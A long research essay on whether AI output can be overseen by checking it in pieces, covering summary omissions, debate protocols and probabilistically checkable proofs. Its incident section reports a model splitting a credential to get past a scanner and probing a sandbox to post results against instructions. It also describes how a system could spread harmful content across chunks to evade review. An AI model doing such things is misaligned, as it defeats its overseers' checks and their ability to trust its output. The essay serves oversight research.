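Citations like those in Anthropic's reports let a reviewer check what a summary says. They work well for catching invented claims but not omissions, because an omitted fact has no citation. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) makes this argument about medical tools, concluding that omissions have no equivalent safeguard. Citations also depend on the model choosing the right passages. In Ou and Lapata's experiments, citing was the least effective of three ways to select supporting text from the source.

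Reading randomly chosen originals can reveal omissions because the choice doesn't depend on the summary. Sampling pages within a single document works poorly, though. A reviewer who reads 10 random pages of the hospital report has only a 0.9% chance of seeing both clauses. It's better to sample whole documents. Suppose a careful reviewer reads one report in 20 from beginning to end, chosen at random so that authors can't predict which. A single harmful report has a 5% chance of being read, but if an author submits 20 harmful reports, there is a 64% chance that the reviewer will read at least one.

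Reviewers can also use random reading to estimate how often summaries fail. If a reviewer compares 60 randomly chosen summaries with their originals and finds no serious omission, the true failure rate is probably below 5%, because a failure rate of 5% or more would produce 60 good summaries in a row less than 5% of the time. For Anthropic's system, the most informative sample would come from users whose reports look harmless. Most authors in that sample would have nothing to hide, so the measured rate might not apply to those who do.

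Letting the system decide when to consult the original is less reliable, because a reader often can't tell from a summary that something is missing. In *From Lossy to Verified*, the system could return to the source for the 378 questions that the summaries had led it to get wrong. It rightly did so for most of them but relied on the summary for 106, and the summary contained the answer in only 10 of these.

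### Set questions and checks that start from the source

If the overseer knows the questions in advance, the summariser can answer them directly instead of guessing what matters. For the hospital report, one question might be "Does this page limit or define when a safety rule applies?" The answer for chunk 12 would be yes, and the exemption would go up the tree as a separate item. A fixed list of exemptions and definitions could then reach the overseer in full, even if the rest of the summary lost details. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, using a separate tool to extract users' standing constraints and keep them apart from the summary.

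Somebody has to think of each set question, which was also the weakness of asking local checkers to report more than "harmful" or "harmless". Set questions therefore suit known rules and known kinds of harm. An open summary is still useful for surprises, like the explosives purchases that Anthropic found.

A checker can also start from the source and look for important material that the summary lacks. Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR to do this for hospital records. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences from the notes a doctor would include in a summary. For each new AI-written summary, the model picks the 100 sentences it rates most important, and a second model checks whether the summary covers them. In a blinded review of 25 stays, two doctors looked at up to ten suspected omissions per summary. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 omissions per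 summary, compared with 3.3 for a system in which a language model judged importance. The check cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary.

OmitEHR is cheap enough for routine use, and its results suggest that AI-written summaries often leave out several things a doctor would want to know. But it learns what is important from what doctors included in past summaries. Past summaries of planning reports probably didn't mention exemptions for trial lifts, so a similar tool trained on them might rate the crucial sentence about the exemption as unimportant.

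*ReadingMachine* (2026) goes further by listing the points from the source that are missing from a summary and putting them back. The number of missing points stayed high after repeated passes, partly because the system rewrote its summaries from scratch each time. The detector also sometimes counted a point as missing when the summary had absorbed it into a more general statement. Even an imperfect list is useful to an overseer, who can use it to check for omissions that would otherwise go unnoticed.

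### Second summaries and planted items

Another remedy is to have a second system summarise the same material and give the overseer both reports. If each of three levels of summary keeps a fact with probability 0.9, one report loses 27% of facts. If the two systems lose facts independently, only about 7% would be missing from both reports, and the chance that both hospital clauses reach the overseer would rise from 53% to 86%.

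Independence is again difficult to achieve. The trees have to be separate from the first level up, since two final reports based on the same chunk summaries will both lack whatever those summaries left out. Two copies of one model are also likely to drop the same kinds of fact. Using different models may help, and Salle and colleagues found that models varied widely in how many rules they dropped. But the nine models that summarised novels all tended to emphasise the ends, so models from different developers can still neglect the same material. Cutting the text in different places also adds variety. Wu and colleagues found that moving the chunk boundaries changed their summaries significantly.

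A defender can measure the shared blind spots by adding known facts to copies of ordinary documents, running the whole tree on them, and counting how many of the facts reach the final report. If 73 out of 100 arrive, the survival rate for that kind of fact is about 73%. This estimate doesn't assume that the levels are independent. Counting at each level also shows where facts are lost. Planting two related clauses on distant pages would test whether both arrive and whether the overseer notices the connection.

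*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes a related test of whether a finished summary includes a given fact. The test changes that fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much the summary's probability falls under a language model. The probability should fall more if the summary includes the fact. On 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, the method reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative tested. But the score also reacted to harmless changes of wording. Correcting for this lowered the AUROC to between 0.59 and 0.62, so the method is a weak detector of missing meaning. It also needs someone to name the fact to be tested.

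Planted items have a similar limitation, because they measure survival only for facts that resemble them. An obviously alarming sentence will probably reach the top of any well-built summary tree, so its survival would be little evidence about chunk 12. The most useful items look routine and matter only in combination with something else, which also makes them the hardest to write. A later section discusses how to design such tests for piecewise oversight.

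## Could an AI system exploit the piecewise review of its own output?

An AI system writes every chunk of its output, so it is well placed to spread harmful content across them. To do this on purpose, it would need a goal that its overseer would reject, some knowledge of how reviewers split and check the text, and enough consistency to make the pieces fit together.

Suppose an AI system wrote the hospital report. Its goal could be as modest as opening the building on time, whatever the inspectors think. It would need only a rough idea of how the report is reviewed, because the two clauses are 75 pages apart and would land in different chunks whether reviewers read one page at a time or twenty. It could get that idea from its instructions, from published descriptions of how companies check AI output, or from seeing what a checker rejects.

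Consistency is easiest if one copy of the system writes the whole report, since it can look back at page 12 when it reaches page 87. If separate copies write the chapters, each must write a clause that fits one it hasn't seen. Suppose there are ten equally natural names for the period before a lift officially opens, and the loophole only works if both chapters use the same one. Two people choosing independently would match one time in ten. Two copies of one model would probably match more often, because they tend to make similar choices. Copies might therefore be easier to coordinate than people when writing a document, as Christiano and colleagues hoped they would be when reading one.

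### The OpenAI credential incident

In at least one well-documented case, a model split content to get past a check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. The incident happened during limited, monitored internal use of the model.

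While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions. These were private, but the model tried to recover them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a credential, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the credential so that the scanner never received it whole. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model obtained the solutions.

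After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and gave users more ways to inspect a session. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session, which a later section covers. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards over the next several weeks.

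### What one incident can show

The incident is good evidence that a current model can learn how a checker works and use that knowledge, since the model found a way past the scanner after a single rejection. However, a credential scanner is a simple checker. It's harder to predict what a person or a language model will overlook in a page of prose.

The evidence about consistency is weaker, because the model split only one short string, within a single session. Another incident in OpenAI's account shows that the model could pursue an aim for longer. OpenAI had it compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub, a public website for code. It spent an hour finding a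 weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

An hour of persistence is still far less than a model would need to write matching clauses for different parts of a long report, perhaps days apart. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and Salle and colleagues saw coding agents lose rules when the agents summarised their own work. A model that forgets its instructions may also forget a hidden plan, so training it to remember instructions could also make it better at keeping to a plan. However, a system with a stable goal might not need to remember a plan, because it could reread what it had already written and work out the next step again.

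The incident provides the least evidence about whether the model had a misaligned goal. In both cases, the model was pursuing an assigned task by unauthorised means. It also told the user what it was doing with the credential, which would be strange for a system with a secret aim. A simpler explanation is that it treated the scanner as another obstacle to finishing the task.

That explanation is only partly reassuring. An overseer would reject the evasion whatever the motive, and a model with a worse goal could use the same skill. Published cases probably overrepresent models that state their plans, because a model that split a credential without comment would be harder to catch. Nobody can calculate from this case how often such behaviour occurs without knowing how many sessions OpenAI examined.

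In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the reporter Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", in remarks that the newsletter thezvi reproduces. Altman was explaining a slowdown in training, not the credential incident. The phrase could mean anything from unauthorised shortcuts to models having lasting goals of their own, so it doesn't settle the question.

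No piece of the credential triggered the scanner, but one passage of the model's readable reasoning revealed the evasion, so even a local checker could have caught it by reading that passage. In Hu and Wang's terms, the content was locally benign in what the scanner checked, but not once the reasoning was included. This safeguard only works if models keep writing down what they are doing. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable, meaning that an overseer could less easily tell from its reasoning and behaviour what it was trying to do. Future evasions may therefore be harder to spot this way.

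### Selection without a plan

Training that rewards output for passing checks on individual chunks can also make faults between chunks common, even if the system has no goal, knowledge or plan.

Suppose a model drafts hospital reports. In each round of training, its developers keep the drafts that pass a page-by-page check and train the next version of the model on them. At the start, 70% of drafts are sound, 20% have a fault visible on one page, and 10% have a fault that only shows when someone reads two pages together. The check passes every sound draft, catches 90% of the single-page faults, and misses all the two-page faults. If each new version produces the three kinds of draft in the same proportions as its training data, the mix changes as follows.

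| Training round | Sound | Fault on one page | Fault between pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| After round 1 | 85.4% | 2.4% | 12.2% |
| After round 2 | 87.3% | 0.2% | 12.5% |

The share of reports with any fault has fallen from 30% to under 13%. But the share of faulty reports whose fault lies between pages has risen from a third to 98%, so a developer who looked only at the checker's results would think the problem was nearly solved.

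In this version, faults between pages level off at 12.5%, because they don't help a draft pass. They would keep spreading if the checkers rejected sound drafts more often than drafts with the loophole. Suppose the local checkers also object to pages that delay the hospital's opening. A sound draft has to keep the lifts closed until the inspector has tested them, so the checkers reject one sound draft in five. Drafts with the loophole always pass. The ratio of loophole drafts to sound ones then grows by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25 each round. It starts at 1 to 7, so loophole drafts make up 57% of drafts after 10 rounds and about 93% after 20.

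The model in this example doesn't need to know that anyone checks the pages separately. Training repeatedly favours whatever passes review, so the model ends up producing the same text as an author who was trying to evade the review. Real training is less tidy, and a loophole may rarely give a draft such a steady advantage. Still, the example shows that a report full of faults between chunks isn't by itself evidence of a misaligned goal.

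The two causes call for different defences. Reading the model's reasoning can reveal a plan, but with selection there may be no plan. Selection depends on the feedback in training, though, so developers can counter it by changing the feedback. For example, they could also read a random share of the drafts in full and reject any that contain the loophole. Once they read 20% of drafts this way, the loophole loses its advantage, because drafts with it pass no more often than sound ones. That is a lot of reading, but a penalty heavier than rejection would let them read fewer drafts. One proposal in an older debate is based on this idea.

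### Informed oversight

The older debate concerns informed oversight, the problem of rewarding an AI system correctly when it may know things about its output that the overseer doesn't. Christiano described the problem in a blog post, and Arbital's *Informed oversight* states it formally. An overseer B has a utility function U, which measures how good an outcome is for B. An agent A produces an output y and receives a reward B(y), which is B's estimate of U(y). If this estimate is efficient relative to A, meaning roughly that A can't predict which way it will be wrong, then A can do no better than to aim for what B values.

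For example, suppose B's scores can be up to two points too high or too low, and A doesn't know which. A report worth 8 points has an expected score of 8, and one worth 7 has an expected score of 7, so A should write the better one. Now suppose A knows that the reviewers never notice loopholes between pages, and that leaving out the brake tests makes a report look one point better. A can then expect a score of 9 for a report worth −50.

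Arbital notes that the estimate is hard to make efficient even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. Piecewise review makes this harder because the author has seen the whole text, while each checker has seen only one chunk.

The LessWrong entry *Informed oversight* describes one attempted solution, which is to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its output. The overseer could then use all the information the agent has. But the overseer would have to understand something about how the agent thinks, and the entry says a more general solution would be better. Written reasoning gives the overseer some of this access, and it helped in the credential incident because the model explained itself in plain language.

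In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders proposed making up for rare detection with larger penalties. His solution assumes that the overseer can describe a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the concealment. For a loophole between two pages of the hospital report, the set could contain 4,950 hints, one for each pair of pages to compare. An overseer who follows one hint at random has a 1 in 4,950 chance of finding the loophole. If the loophole earns the model one extra point, a penalty of more than 4,950 points means the model loses points on average by including it.

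Saunders also assumes that the model correctly takes the modified reward into account. In ordinary training, a model might write thousands of drafts without ever receiving the penalty, and so never learn to avoid it. False alarms would make learning even harder. If comparing two harmless pages wrongly triggered the penalty once in every 1,000 comparisons, reports without the loophole would receive it almost as often as reports with it. The average penalty would still be higher for reports with the loophole, but the model would need a very large number of examples to learn this. Saunders acknowledges that estimating the chance of detection and finding a suitable set of hints for more general cases are unsolved problems. Another proposal, discussed in the next section, is to reward a second AI system for pointing out flaws.

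### Are small pieces safer or blinder?

Splitting a text limits how much a checker can see, but also how much the text can influence the checker. Researchers who worked on iterated amplification disagreed about which effect matters more. They distinguished a high-bandwidth overseer, who can read as much as time allows, from a low-bandwidth overseer, who can receive only short messages from a limited set.

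The best argument for small pieces is in Christiano's *Universality and security amplification*. He wanted overseers to be corrigible, which here means honest, helpful and willing to follow instructions. An attack is a series of messages that makes an overseer stop behaving this way, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group's work. Extra overseers help against random lapses, because two people are unlikely to have the same lapse at once, but not against an attack, because an argument that persuades one copy of a person will persuade ten copies too. Christiano proposes breaking every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

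This requires a measure of simplicity. Christiano imagines asking a well-meaning person for a random question, and defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that the person comes up with Q. Half the time, the person thinks of a random larger question and picks one of the N subquestions that arise in answering it. A subquestion that comes up in many larger questions is therefore more probable, and so simpler. For example, someone might ask when an event happened in order to find out whether it helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

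If every question has 16 subquestions, the person reaches a given subquestion in this way with at least 1/32 of the combined probability of all the larger questions that lead to it. So the subquestion is sure to be simpler than the question it came from if those larger questions are together more than 32 times as probable as that question. Each subquestion therefore has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original, since 2⁵ is 32. Christiano is sure that this definition isn't the right one and expects that researchers can improve it.

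The method works if the simplest attack is more complex than the questions that the group can't break down any further. Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He calculates that ten people could generate about two million questions a year, and guesses that with some effort to look for attacks, they would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling. He therefore thinks that people could test directly whether 100 million random questions contain an attack.

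Christiano accepts that the group will lose some abilities. If no translator may look at a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the group may not know French at all and have to consult a dictionary. He hopes that a large enough group could still reach arbitrarily difficult conclusions by reasoning, and learn what it doesn't know from outside sources, including human experts.

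The opposing argument is that safety depends on some of the lost abilities. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai points out that people can't apply much of their knowledge of language, or of what other people want, unless they see a whole request in context. They may need this knowledge even to notice that a sentence is ambiguous. An overseer that sees only small pieces will therefore read requests too literally, without realising it has misunderstood them. The hospital report has the same problem, because "trial operation" seems clear on both pages. Dai adds that learning from outside experts doesn't avoid the dilemma, because questions in large chunks risk corrupting the experts and questions in small chunks don't get all the information.

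In the discussion that followed Dai's post, Saunders described this as a trade-off. Overseers who receive more information could be competent but might end up working towards bad outcomes, while those limited to a very restricted set of questions could have the right intentions but lack competence. He was unsure whether any level of restriction in between would be good enough on both counts.

Saunders favored small pieces because a limited set of questions allows a lot of preparation. An overseer with 15 minutes might miss an ambiguity, but AI researchers could spend much longer working out how to find such ambiguities, then train the overseer to do it. Dai objected that overseers who follow such training on tiny inputs would be "human transistors", carrying out an algorithm that a programmer could write instead. Christiano replied that an algorithm might work but be far too slow, and that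 amplification could turn it into something competitive. He also thought people could do much more with small inputs than hand-written code can. Saunders admitted that his idea might fail and wanted to test it in experiments such as Ought's.

Part of the disagreement was about which failures count as incorrigible. Dai gave the example of an AI system that, when asked to make money, secretly hacks into its user's bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano considers this a failure of competence. He would call the system incorrigible if it hid the hack to avoid being corrected, and he thinks such behaviour is easier to prevent because the system has to actively do something wrong. Dai later said that he had misunderstood Christiano's use of "corrigible", and Christiano called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his approach.

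Christiano acknowledges that a group of overseers can go wrong even if no single piece can corrupt any of them. For example, a system might ask one overseer "What does the user want?" and then ask another "What behavior is best according to those values?" The answer to the first question is only an approximation, and a system that pursues it single-mindedly may have a reason to stop the user from correcting it. In the discussion with Dai, Christiano recommended asking what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room for finding out more. His example shows that splitting up oversight can itself create a problem, even when each question looks harmless and there is no hostile author.

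Today's piecewise checks get little of the protection that Christiano had in mind. On his measure, 10³⁰ random questions correspond to a complexity of about 100 bits. At roughly one bit per letter, a page of 2,000 letters contains about 2,000 bits, which is enough room for a persuasive argument or an instruction aimed at the checker. Yet the page is still too small to show how its exemption interacts with a clause 75 pages away. Page-sized chunks do limit the damage, because a passage that manipulates the checker of page 40 never reaches the other 99 checkers. If a single reader checked the entire report, the same passage could influence the verdict on all of it.

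## Can a long argument be judged one step at a time?

When an AI system's output is an argument, such as a mathematical proof or the case for opening a hospital, the harm is that people accept a false conclusion. Arguments seem well suited to piecewise checking. If each step relies only on earlier steps, and the checker of a step can see the ones that step relies on, the argument is sound exactly when every step is sound, so alarm-if-any is the right aggregation rule.

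The difficulty is the number of steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A reviewer who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 950 to have a 95% chance. If 100 steps were wrong, a reviewer who checked 20 would find at least one flaw about 88% of the time. So the reviewer needs either help locating the flaw or an argument that a single flaw can't overturn.

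### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Checking every step doesn't help if people misjudge the steps. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) measured how well people judge them. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims, each supported by short quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

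Judges saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did. Ought also tested a shorter version, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, and a version with no argument. Ought collected 2,722 judgements across the three versions.

| What the judges saw | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | Accuracy |
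|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 26 of 26 | 2 of 25 | 55% |
| The main claim with quotations | 24 of 26 | 9 of 25 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 24 of 25 | 10 of 24 | 69% |

The full method caught nearly all the false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones (58%). These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the pass mark for each version after seeing the data. With another plausible pass mark, the full method's accuracy fell to 59%. Ought doesn't claim that adding subclaims worked better than using quotations alone.

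One mistake involved the false claim that a film features high-school activists. Quotations calling the activists "rich kids" and "brats" seemed to support the claim. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for that was scattered through the review and didn't fit into a 200-character rebuttal. Like fact-checkers that verify one claim at a time, the judges lacked the context that changed the quotations' meaning.

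In another case, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a banned film's political statement was spreading. The subclaims showed only that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading abroad and that it made political statements. The reviewer was actually pleased about its artistic treatment of history. Judges didn't notice that the main claim didn't follow from the subclaims, and the opposing expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations.

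### Debate as a way to find the flaw

An opponent who could explain what was wrong would have helped in that case. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that training would favour honest answers.

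The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument. If the argument has 1,000 steps, an opponent who knows where the flaw is can say which half contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check. Debate can also help with the hospital report because the opponent, unlike a local checker, can read all 100 pages and show the judge chunks 12 and 87 together.

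"AI safety via debate" (2018) proved that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate. PSPACE includes problems whose full solution may take exponentially many steps. However, the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where the error is.

### Obfuscated arguments

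*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often produce a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It differs from the problem of informed oversight, in which the author knows something the overseer doesn't, because here even the dishonest debater may not know which step is wrong.

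Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number created as a factoring challenge. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. A quick mathematical test shows that it does, without revealing what they are, so the honest debater presents the test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues as follows:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
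2. It has no prime factor greater than X, apart from itself.
3. It therefore has no other prime factors.

At least one of the first two statements must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. If the debaters keep splitting the range, the honest debater has to guess in every round. After ten rounds, the chance of having picked a false statement every time is roughly 1 in 1,000, so the judge will probably see a true statement.

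The honest debater can still object that there must be a flaw somewhere, but the dishonest debater can make the same objection to the honest debater's proof. If the judge accepts such objections, any long argument can lose, including a correct one, but if the judge rejects them, obfuscated arguments win.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof should be much easier than finding a factor, so failing to find a mistake is better evidence that there isn't one. They couldn't find such an obvious difference between the honest and dishonest arguments about physics.

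They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find any flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. They expect that many important decisions can't be justified with either kind of argument. For example, an expert with long experience may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step.

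### Cross-examination

Barnes and Christiano had already found remedies for simpler tricks. To stop a debater from changing what its words mean, they save a copy of it each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later question this copy, which has no record of what was said afterward. In the hospital report, the opponent could ask the copy saved at chunk 12 whether visitors will ride in lifts during trial operation. Answering no would contradict chunk 87, while answering yes would reveal the loophole.

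They also let debaters dispute whether a set of true claims supports the conclusion. An honest debater could then object to the reordered story about the bakery.

With debaters of unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate to problems in NEXP, a class believed to be larger than PSPACE. But it doesn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem, because a debater can answer precisely and consistently about every step without anyone knowing which step is wrong.

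### Doubly efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes dealing with hidden flaws by making the author write out the whole argument. In outline, one AI system gives every step of its reasoning in enough detail for a person to judge it. An opposing system checks all the steps and names one it disputes, and a person judges only that step.

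"Doubly efficient" means that the debaters and the judge's side can both do their part with realistic resources. For a task that takes T steps and S units of memory, the theorem requires work on the order of T log T from the debaters and S log T from the judge's side. The number of human judgements is constant, so if the argument grows from 1,000 steps to a million, the debaters' work grows about 2,000-fold but people make no more judgements. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

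An opponent that can test every step can find any flaw. In the factoring example, the dishonest debater would have to write out the evidence that no factor lies below X, which would be impossibly long. This guarantee depends on the opponent being able to predict how a person would judge a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to human judgements that vary at random, but it would still count a mistake that people make consistently as the right answer.

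The method requires an argument short enough to write down in full, which limits it to conclusions that the debaters can justify explicitly and excludes those that rest on an expert's unexplained intuition.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol designed to keep the debates short without requiring anyone to locate the flaw. It gives the two AI systems different jobs.

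1. The prover answers a question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
4. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until a person can judge what is left.

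In each round, the prover gains points if the estimator's new probabilities shift in the direction the prover predicted and loses points if they shift the other way. Later rounds count for more, and in the last round the human verdict replaces the new probabilities.

Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, each of those on ten more, and so on down to 1,000 basic steps, one of which is wrong, though nobody knows which. The estimator can give each of the ten subclaims a 10% chance of being the false one. The prover picks one, which is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. In the next round it is off by about 0.01, then 0.001. The prover can't gain much from such small errors, so the estimator defeats the argument by reporting its uncertainty honestly.

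A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a correct argument. It could claim that exactly one of ten true subclaims is false, and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. Each probability would be off by only 0.1, but the estimator would be completely wrong about the conclusion.

The protocol therefore needs an assumption called stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because when each has a 10% chance of being judged wrongly, the chance that at least one is can be as high as 100%. But suppose 600 of 900 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. About 150 of the 600 would have to be judged wrongly to remove the majority, so ρ is only about 4 (600/150), even though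 there are many more subclaims.

### What the theorem guarantees

The two-part theorem concerns yes-or-no questions for which a person could in principle check a proof of the right answer, whichever it is. The argument has d levels, with q subclaims at each split.

- If a prover can correctly answer every subclaim it uses, and its decomposition is ρ-stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator.
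- For any prover that answers a share c of the original questions correctly, some estimator can hold its average reward to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a margin of error.

The prover therefore gets the most reward by answering correctly, provided η is small enough. But its reward may be tiny, so a trainer may need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal.

For example, an argument with three subclaims at each split and seven levels has 3⁷ = 2,187 basic steps. If every claim needs all three of its subclaims, ρ is 3 and ρ^d is also 2,187, so the debate saves nothing over searching the whole argument. If all three subclaims are true and any two would be enough, this redundancy lowers ρ to 1.5 and ρ^d to about 17.

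The estimator's size also limits the method. It grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims per claim and η is the margin of error. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the guarantee is only practical when each claim has few subclaims. Halving the margin of error makes the estimator four times as large.

Only the first part of the theorem requires stability. If a prover offers an unstable argument, the estimator can still win whether the argument is true or false, so the protocol may reject correct answers but doesn't reward obfuscated ones. This is a sensible way to fail when safety matters, but it rules out most long mathematical proofs, because their conclusions depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument.

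A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem. The earlier definition of stability used conditional probabilities, and the corrected one uses the separate probability of each subclaim.

The results are also averages over many questions, so they don't guarantee the right verdict in any particular debate. More importantly, the proof builds the estimator with a procedure that requires the correct answers, so nobody can run it in practice. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but it still has to be found through training.

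### Experiments with trained debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long passages, using larger language models in place of the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear improvement. The provers' average rewards stayed negative or near zero, and their subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

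Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn. Their evidence for that is weak. They acknowledge that the models were small and the debates shallow, and that they didn't test obfuscated arguments. The smallest prover barely changed during training, so we can't infer much from its failure about what a prover that had learned to play would do. They also trained the estimator to match the stand-in judge's verdicts instead of using the game's own reward. They don't regard the result as a refutation of the protocol.

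Simpler forms of debate have done better. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained language models on mathematics problems with known answers, using another language model as the judge. When a single model trained on the judge's scores, its scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell because it had learned to produce answers that the judge scored highly even when they were wrong. Training with debate could reduce this problem.

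Much of the benefit of debate may come from a single good criticism. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested debates about code, logic and mathematics in which a critic could agree or disagree with a proposed solution. The judge did just as well after the critic's opening speech alone as after further rebuttals, so leaving out the rebuttals could save work. But a debater trained to win might behave differently from a critic who is free to agree. None of these results shows that debate can defeat a deliberately obfuscated argument.

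### Proofs that can't hide a flaw

Mathematicians have a much better answer to the sampling problem, called a probabilistically checkable proof. It is written in a special code so that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise the central result, the PCP theorem, in their 2023 paper. For any problem whose solutions a computer can verify in a reasonable time, an author can efficiently encode the solution so that reading just three random bits gives a meaningful test.

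The code works by spreading every part of the message over many places. A simple example takes three bits, a, b and c, and records whether the sum of each possible selection of them is even (0) or odd (1). The table shows the encodings of two messages that differ only in their last bit.

| Entry | Message 101 | Message 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 |
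| a + b | 1 | 1 |
| a + c | 0 | 1 |
| b + c | 1 | 0 |
| a + b + c | 0 | 1 |

Changing one bit of the message changes half of the entries. An author who alters only one or two entries breaks the pattern that links them to the rest. For instance, the entries for a and for b + c must add up to the entry for a + b + c, which a checker can test by reading those three entries. This code is far too long for real use, since a 1,000-bit message would need 2^1000 entries, but the PCP theorem uses much shorter codes.

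An encoded proof also lets the checker test whether the solution obeys the rules of the problem. A false statement has no valid solution to encode, so whatever the author writes fails a fixed share of the tests. If each test has an even chance of exposing a false proof, 20 independent tests miss it less than one time in a million. By comparison, checking 20 steps of the ordinary 1,000-step argument misses its flaw 98% of the time.

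### Why this doesn't work for prose

The PCP theorem needs an exact rule for what counts as a solution, such as the rule for checking "this number has a factor below X". There is no such rule for "this hospital is safe to open", because its truth depends partly on human judgement, which the checker can consult but can't write out as a formula. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false for computations that consult such a black box. The code uses arithmetic to mix parts of a proof, and no known arithmetic turns a person's separate opinions of chunks 12 and 87 into an opinion of a mixture of the two.

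Ordinary prose also has no enforced code, so an author can write one false sentence in a thousand and leave the rest correct. Encoding the finished text would not help, because the result would faithfully preserve the flawed argument, and the checker would have to process the whole text to produce it. Formal mathematics avoids these obstacles, but a computer can often check every step of a formal proof anyway.

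Some of the benefit remains if the argument is robust. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed a protocol with one AI system and no opponent, for computations that consult human judgement. They assume that the result stays the same if a small share of the human answers change. A false result then requires many wrong answers, and random checks can find one. If the result can be wrong only when more than 10% of the answers are wrong, 29 random checks will find a wrong answer at least 95% of the time, however long the argument is.

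The checker also has to confirm that the right questions were asked and that the answers lead to the stated result. The protocol does this mathematically, so it needs a formal description of how the answers are combined, even though the answers can be human opinions. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method works for every computation, because some computations depend on every answer, and the checker then has to verify all of them.

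They suggest making more tasks robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would do little for the hospital report, because five people who see only chunk 12 would probably all approve it for the same reason.

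## How far do overlapping windows and random boundaries help?

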